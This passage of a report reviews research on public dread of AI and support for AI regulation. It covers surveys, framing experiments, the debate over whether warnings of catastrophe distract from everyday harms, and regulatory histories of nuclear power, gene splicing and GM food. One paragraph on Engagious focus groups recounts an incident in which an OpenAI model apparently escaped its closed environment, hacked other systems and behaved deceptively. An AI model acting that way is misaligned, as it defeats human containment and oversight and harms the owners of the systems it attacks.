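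People can agree that AI requires regulation without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposals for governing AI that varied at random on three features. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first won roughly 56 percent of their comparisons, and those that put innovation first won 44 percent. This gap was about four times as large as the gap on either of the other two features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI risky, found its effects on society unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally.

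The experiment also compared AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Military AI can kill many people at once, so if dread drives the demand for strict rules, the preference for safety should have been strongest there. It was about equally strong in all three. Respondents did distinguish between the uses in other ways, favouring international rules most clearly for warfare. They had read a balanced summary of benefits and risks before each set of choices, which may have calmed some of them. Still, the dread prediction is about differences between uses of AI, and dread seems to have made no difference to the preference for safety.

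Support for regulation doesn't always mean support for caution. Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was too small to be statistically significant.

The evidence on trust is mixed. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked a nationally representative sample about measures ranging from slowing AI development to banning advanced systems. Perceived risk and trust in government predicted support for both mild and strong measures, while people who trusted AI companies and AI technology were less supportive. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted support.

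The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Someone who distrusts the government can agree that AI "requires regulation" and still not want officials to have the power to ban it. If so, trust in government should matter more as proposals become more specific, as they are by the time legislators vote on them.

Both studies find that worried people are more supportive of regulation, but neither can show that the worry came first. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason might both call it risky and back a ban to express that dislike.

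### Fear, hope and the belief that rules work

An experiment can get around this problem by changing how afraid people are. Johanna Roniger ran one with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The first focused on the dangers, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

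The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave AI's existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But when Roniger asked about a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, the fearful article had no advantage. All three articles increased support for the agency, the hopeful one slightly more than the others, though the differences between articles were not statistically significant.

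Roniger's analysis suggests that two effects offset each other. Participants who felt more fear supported the agency more, but so did those who believed that regulation would be effective, and the hopeful article strengthened that belief. It also seemed more credible than the fearful one. But for a six-month pause in some AI development, the fearful article produced the most support, and feeling hopeful reduced support. People may need less faith in regulators to back a pause than to back a new agency.

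Roniger wrote the articles, and they may differ in more than emotional tone. Roniger also acknowledges that the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Since all three articles were about catastrophe, the experiment can't show whether fear of a biased hiring system or a deepfake would work the same way.

A study of climate policy suggests that dread can reduce support. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults how much they supported nine policies, including higher taxes on fossil fuels and more public transport, and then how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100. People who felt more fear supported the policies more (a standardised coefficient of 0.20), while people who felt more dread supported them less (−0.24).

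This result doesn't directly contradict the dread prediction, because the dread factor describes how a group as a whole sees a hazard, while Gradidge and colleagues measured a passing mood that may have had nothing to do with the climate. The result is also statistically fragile. The emotions and gender together explained only 5.2 percent of the variance in support. With ten emotions in the analysis, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005, but the values were 0.032 for fear and 0.010 for dread. Fear and dread are also similar feelings, and two similar measures in one regression can easily have opposite signs.

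To explain their result, Gradidge and colleagues draw on the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people who see a serious threat and believe they can do something about it try to reduce the danger. If they feel helpless, they try to reduce their fear instead, for example by rejecting the message. A press release about the study, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), describes dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, which may leave people doubting that any policy would work.

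For AI, it is important whether people believe a law would work. The 1978 control scale doesn't measure this belief, because it covers only whether people can protect themselves. Two people who think they could do nothing personally about an engineered pandemic would give the same control rating, even if one thinks laboratory inspections would prevent it and the other thinks nothing would. The first person has much more reason to support a law.

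Demand for a rule can be modeled simply as H × E, where H is how bad the harm seems and E is the share of it that people think the rule would prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone rates loss of control over AI at 90 out of 100 and sexual deepfakes at 50, but expects a law to prevent 10 percent of the first harm and 40 percent of the second. Demand is then 9 for the loss-of-control law and 20 for the deepfake law, so the less dreaded harm could attract more support for regulation.

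### Which AI harms people want regulated

Polls from late 2026 consistently show that most Americans want more rules for AI. In an October survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), independents (56 percent) and Republicans (61 percent) wanted more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a similar majority from a University of Southern California survey, along with distrust of large technology companies in both parties. In a Harris survey for a Harvard research centre, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026).

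Fear can't be the only reason these majorities support regulation. In the Navigator survey, frequent users of AI were more often hopeful than anxious (40 percent to 26 percent), yet 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57 percent of people who said they love AI.

More worry about AI evidently doesn't always go with more support for regulating it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin report on an October 2025 survey, found that 57 percent of adults aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those over 65. In the seven-country study, however, older people supported regulation more, though the samples and questions differed.

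Like Travis M., Eom and colleagues found that people worried more about society (49 percent saw a high risk) than about themselves (24 percent). Many people who want rules for AI may therefore be thinking of what it could do to others.

The polls are less helpful on which harms should come first. Navigator Research asked people to pick their two greatest concerns from a list. The leading choice, at 44 percent, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Economic harms such as job losses and social harms such as fake content followed at 35 percent each. Someone worried about scam calls and someone worried about a pandemic would both have picked the first option, so its lead is weak evidence about dread.

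*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents gave the two about the same priority even though loss of control is close to the top of the dread scale and job loss is well below it.

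One reason dread may not predict support for regulation is that survey questions let people support everything. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 91 percent of adults called guardrails for AI important, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. When nearly everyone says yes, there is little variation in support for differences in dread to explain. Dread might still affect which harms people care about most, but testing that requires questions that ask them to compare harms.

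### Strong support, low salience

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Survey measures of it depend heavily on how many issues people may choose. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Echelon Insights asked voters for the country's biggest problem and then for the second biggest (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). Navigator Research let people choose five priorities for the president and Congress. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC let people name many issues as among the most important to their vote (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

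| Reported by | Date | What people chose | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights | June 2026 | The biggest problem | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights | June 2026 | The two biggest problems | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Five priorities | 21% | Inflation and the cost of living, 61% |
| EconoTimes | October 2026 | Issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

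AI ranks far below the cost of living as a priority, however the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2026) found the same priorities in July, when voters wanted congressional candidates to talk about economic issues far more than anything else.

AI's salience rose quickly before the election. In Navigator's surveys, the share of people who put AI among their five priorities went from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October, level with crime and taxes. Support for more regulation rose only six points between December and October, from 60 to 66 percent. Most people already favoured more regulation, and the main change was in how much they cared about the issue.

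Whether fear of AI affects how people vote matters for the dread prediction, because a legislator can safely ignore a large majority if hardly anyone votes on the issue. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent included AI or data centres, while 93 percent included inflation. Their judgment was reasonable at the time, since only 1 percent of likely voters in competitive districts named AI as the issue Congress should make a top priority in Navigator Research's May survey, *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026).

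The election didn't make AI a leading national issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters surveyed named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten or so were divided among all other issues, including AI, health care and immigration.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, mattered more to voters. They were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Before the midterms, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders' *One issue where Republicans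 and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

A data centre would score low for dread on the 1978 scales, since it rarely kills anyone and people have lived near warehouses and power lines for generations. But residents can see it, and they know they want the authorities to refuse permission to build. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". The issue's success fits the idea that people act on a harm when they can see a remedy, and is hard to explain by dread alone.

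Even so, opposition to data centres changed fewer votes than these figures might suggest. Most voters who opposed the centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also objected to having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

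## Whether warnings of catastrophe displace concern about everyday harms

AI competes with the cost of living and other issues for voters' attention, and AI harms may also compete with one another. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of AI catastrophe reduces attention to the harms AI causes now. If this is right, dread could distort AI law by both speeding up rules on catastrophic harm and delaying rules on other harms.

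### The argument and what it assumes

Hanna and Bender (2024), in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, argued that the real threat of AI is wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also listed discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. The article first appeared online in Scientific American in August 2023, as *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on that over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Three months earlier, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

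The journal Nature's editors made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They said that fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) quote its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival, "are not constructive".

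Bender repeated the argument in May 2026, this time about AI companies' own warnings. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that companies that present their products as a danger to humanity are making "unsubstantiated claims of power".

These critics make two separate claims. The first is that companies, summits and legislatures spend time on extinction that they would otherwise spend on discrimination or surveillance. The second is that ordinary people care less about harms such as biased hiring after reading about extinction. The second claim needs a psychological mechanism, and the obvious candidate is a limited capacity for worry.

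### What happened to climate worry during the pandemic

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so that when one concern grows, others shrink, to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Some evidence fits this idea. After the 2008 recession, people became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious, as Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) recount in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*.

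COVID-19 was a tougher test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is didn't change significantly. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real. When the researchers asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

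People did talk about the climate much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of tweets from the UK in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064 percent over the following months.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, distinguish a finite pool of worry from a finite pool of attention. They tracked worry and attention through the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

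By contrast, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* reports a decline in words expressing fear and anxiety across nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. But the decline may reflect a change in who was posting about the climate, whereas Evensen and colleagues followed the same individuals.

Applied to AI, this research suggests that warnings of catastrophe could make people discuss everyday harms less often without making them worry less about them. Both worries might even rise together, because feelings about one threat can spread to another, which psychologists call affect generalisation. This seems more likely between two harms from the same technology than between a virus and the climate.

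The type of survey question also affects whether displacement appears in the results. When people must pick their greatest concerns, as in Navigator Research's survey, one answer can gain only if another loses, even if people are just as worried about both as before. Asking people to rate each concern separately avoids this problem, but it may miss displacement that appears only when people have to choose.

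### The headline experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiments had 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

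Each experiment had four groups. Members of three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, which were all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures:

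- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it occurred

Study 1 used the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people's answers might mix likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

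The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
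| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
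| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause one, although the evidence for this is weak on the ten-point scale. Their ratings of immediate harms also rose in six of the seven estimates, whereas they should have fallen if worry were finite. Only one of those increases, in Study 1, is statistically significant. There, the catastrophe headlines raised belief in AI's capability for immediate harm by more than half as much as they raised belief in its capability for catastrophe.

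The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its p-value was below 0.01 before the adjustment and 0.051 after it, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. A fall on this measure makes psychological sense, because algorithmic bias may seem less serious next to extinction, even to someone who thinks it no less likely than before.

Study 3, which had a larger sample, did not replicate the fall. Hoes and Gilardi found an increase of 0.11 points, and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3. That result is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 among Americans. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

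Participants in all groups thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings are hard to take literally, like the German public's mild rating of human extinction. A scale that stops at 10 may leave no room to rate extinction as worse than widespread job losses.

In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less aware of current ones. This is more cautious than the article's title and closer to what the experiments can show. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while the critics worry about years of coverage.

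Questionnaires are also poorly suited to detecting distraction, because a question about biased hiring reminds people of a harm they might otherwise not have thought about. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank harms and gave them a petition to sign. These tasks are closer to real choices, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

### Tests since 2024

AI and the news about it have changed a great deal since June 2024. Later studies have tested parts of the question, mostly with weaker designs.

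In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it hardly did. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. They collected data between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers 97 people gave before and after reading this packet.

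Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Readers of the packet became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society (a factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and lost some confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37 in favour of a change). Their expectations about AI replacing human workers stayed about the same (a factor of 7 in favour of no change). The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what the readers had just read.

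An hour or less of alarming reading did not make people dismiss the prospect of AI taking over human work. However, the researchers asked what people expected and preferred, not how worried they were. They also compared these readers' answers only with their earlier ones, not with those of a control group. Because the packet also covered social harms, the study doesn't isolate the effect of reading about catastrophe.

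Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Here, too, a dramatic claim about AI's future slightly increased worry about a diffuse harm, but the evidence is only indirect because the forecasts weren't about catastrophe.

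Concern about everyday harms was still very high in 2026. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a May survey of 1,519 Americans, found that 86 percent were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82 percent about job loss and 81 percent about bias. Nobody knows what these figures would have been without three years of warnings about extinction, but they are so high that the warnings are unlikely to have displaced much concern.

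### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe have the opposite complaint to Hanna and Bender's, that the public responds to everyday harms and ignores extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk.

In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans using a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, which prevented people from rating every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

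Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This ranking neither follows the dread scale nor reverses it. Weapons of mass destruction are among the most dreaded risks, and they ranked above inequality, a typical diffuse harm. Extinction may have ranked low because people find it implausible or remote, not because it is catastrophic. Trippenbach and colleagues offer several such explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test can't distinguish between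 these explanations.

Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. Removing one message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", raised the mental health average to about zero. A better-written message about extinction might have raised that theme's average too.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners with a strategy to defend, but they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, since they believe AI could cause it and are writing for people who agree. A bigger difficulty is that people can rate a message about jobs as the most compelling without it creating much demand for a law. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

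In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The scripts began with current harms, including those involving jobs, data centres and children, then moved on to catastrophe. The firm reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that the catastrophic part failed with conservatives in July. The evidence in that part was warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

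For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people who would earlier have dismissed them as scaremongering.

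This fits the finding from the 1980s that a small accident can alarm people if they take it as a sign of worse to come. It also suggests that concern about present harms can lead people to worry about catastrophe instead of competing with that worry. Engagious put current harms first in the scripts because it expected this effect. But it used small groups, changed other parts of the script between rounds, and never tested the reverse order, so the order may not matter.

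In the July groups, people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures Engagious recommends include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch. If this pattern of support holds more widely, legislators could find support for rules against catastrophe among voters who are mainly thinking about their children or their jobs.

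### Attention inside institutions

People may be able to worry about every harm at once, but legislative committees have a limited number of hearing days, foundations have limited budgets, and agencies can hire only so many specialists. A committee that spends an hour on engineered pandemics can't use that hour to examine hiring software. The experiments didn't measure these tradeoffs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the critics' claims with Hoes and Gilardi's results and treat the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

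In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7 talks on AI known as the Hiroshima process focused too much on technical safety and speculative catastrophe, leaving a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, privacy violations, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources.

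The review makes a good case that these harms are real and that academics have studied them. It is weaker evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from them, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues didn't measure how much of either agenda went to catastrophe or show that the time would otherwise have gone to everyday harms.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply to the critics by dividing the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, corporate messaging about the distant future, and legislation aimed at future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it took anything away from addressing present harms.

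Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that growth, and probably for the rise in fear as well. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also point out that an international summit will tend to focus on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss.

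Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development. The examples still refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that governments ignored everyday harms. But governments might have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, since legislators spend time even on a bill that a governor vetoes.

Displacement might also appear in news coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement and the UK summit. An article could count towards more than one category.

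| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | child abuse material, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use |

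Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0 percent of the articles, almost twice as many as all existential risks combined, and economic harms appeared in about a quarter. Warnings of catastrophe evidently did not displace everyday harms from the news. Existential risks appeared in a somewhat higher share of articles in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent).

These figures have weaknesses. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from collecting most of the articles they identified. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used to sort the harms, put about 15 percent of a hand-checked sample into clearly wrong categories. Advice on building biological weapons counts as content safety, so the existential category leaves out part of what this report calls catastrophic harm. A count of articles gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short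 item about privacy. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that English-language media amplified the catastrophic narrative throughout 2023, and an average over almost three years could hide such a burst.

Search data suggest that the public didn't focus on AI catastrophe for long. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters and the UK summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as news of suicides linked to chatbots spread. Swoboda and colleagues add that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding.

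Warnings of extinction seem to have influenced summit organisers more than newspaper readers. The distraction hypothesis is therefore most plausible for the institutions where researchers have collected the least data. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer or regulator concerned with present harms might focus on removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do little to prevent a catastrophe. To find out how often such trade-offs are made at the expense of work on everyday harms, researchers would need to track the budgets, staff and hearing schedules of particular institutions before and after they took up catastrophic risk.

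## Whether law followed dread for nuclear power, gene splicing, GM food and air pollution

Most AI laws are only a few years old, so it is too early to know which will seem wise. Nuclear power, gene splicing, genetically modified (GM) food and air pollution have much longer records. For each, we can compare how frightened people were, what prompted governments to act, what the law required and how dangerous the hazard turned out to be.

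### Nuclear power

Strict federal control of American reactors came before the public dreaded them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors but required them to get one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. Reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs, so Congress had reasons to license them that had little to do with public opinion. Congress also wanted to get the industry started, and in 1957 it capped the damages that companies would owe after an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

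By then fear of nuclear power was growing. It already stood out for the dread it evoked in the 1978 study, published the year before the Three Mile Island accident. But fear didn't reliably win votes. In June 1976 about two-thirds of California's voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted reactors unless their owners met strict conditions on safety and liability. State legislators had just passed milder laws, one of which blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste.

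After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped granting operating licences until 1980. It then ordered changes to operator training, control rooms and instruments, and required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. A frightening event clearly led to tighter rules on a dreaded technology. But the accident doesn't explain why American utilities gave up on new reactors. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, construction costs had risen, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

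This strictness looks odd given the death rates. *Health, Economy, and Environment* (Gohlke, Hrynkow and Portier) compares deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 100,000 American homes use in a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Estimated deaths per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.62 | 195,778 |
| Oil | 18.43 | 8,846 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 8,440 |
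| Nuclear | 0.074 | 229 |

Coal's death rate per unit of electricity is about 330 times nuclear power's. The rates come from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), which found the heaviest health burden from the fuels that pollute outdoor air most. According to Our World in Data, long-term illness accounts for 88 to 99 percent of the deaths, and the figures include cancers from nuclear power and reflect European plants. The worldwide total for coal is therefore probably too low, since many plants outside Europe have poorer pollution controls. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) uses the same source for fossil fuels but its own estimate for nuclear power.

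*Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions from historical and projected nuclear power* estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. That figure assumes that coal and gas plants would otherwise have supplied all the electricity, which favors nuclear power, because some countries might have built dams or used less electricity instead.

Nuclear power's low death rate doesn't prove that its strict rules were a mistake, because the rules may be one reason for it. The looser regulation of coal is harder to defend. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) attributes about 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. These deaths were scattered and hard to trace, and for decades many older plants escaped the standards Congress set for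 new ones.

### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, became controversial in the 1970s because scientists in the field warned about its risks. There had been no accident and no known victim. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread.

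In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most gene-splicing work, with stricter safeguards for experiments likely to be more dangerous, including better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The organisers kept germ warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so the meeting's success is weak evidence that scientists can settle harder questions in the same way.

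The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments. But NIH could enforce them only by withholding grants, so it had no power over private companies.

Harvard's plan for a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then set off a local dispute. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. A review board of ordinary residents spent months questioning scientists, then recommended letting the work go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than NIH's. The council wrote this recommendation into law in February 1977.

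Congress considered more than a dozen bills on gene splicing in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the NIH guidelines to companies. None passed, after scientific societies lobbied against them and new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH began loosening its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions. No known epidemic has come from this research.

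The dread prediction fits the timing of the gene-splicing rules, which arrived before any harm had occurred. It fits their strictness poorly, since the national rules were conditions on grants and the strictest of them lasted only a few years. The prediction for unfamiliar harms fits better, because researchers slowed down, gathered evidence and relaxed once they had it. Public worry didn't last either. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) reported polls from 1984 to 1986 in which Americans ranked genetic engineering only 12th of 15 environmental risks.

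### GM food

The United States and Europe regulated GM crops in almost opposite ways, which suggests that a technology's characteristics don't determine how governments regulate it. The European Community began requiring special approval for GM organisms in 1990. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat foods from GM plants much like other foods, with voluntary consultations before sale.

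The European Union (EU) stopped approving GM products in 1998, after several member states turned against them, and resumed only in 2004. By then, new rules required safety assessments, labelling and records tracing products from farm to shop. Since 2015, member states have also been able to ban the cultivation of EU-approved GM crops, and more than half used that power at once.

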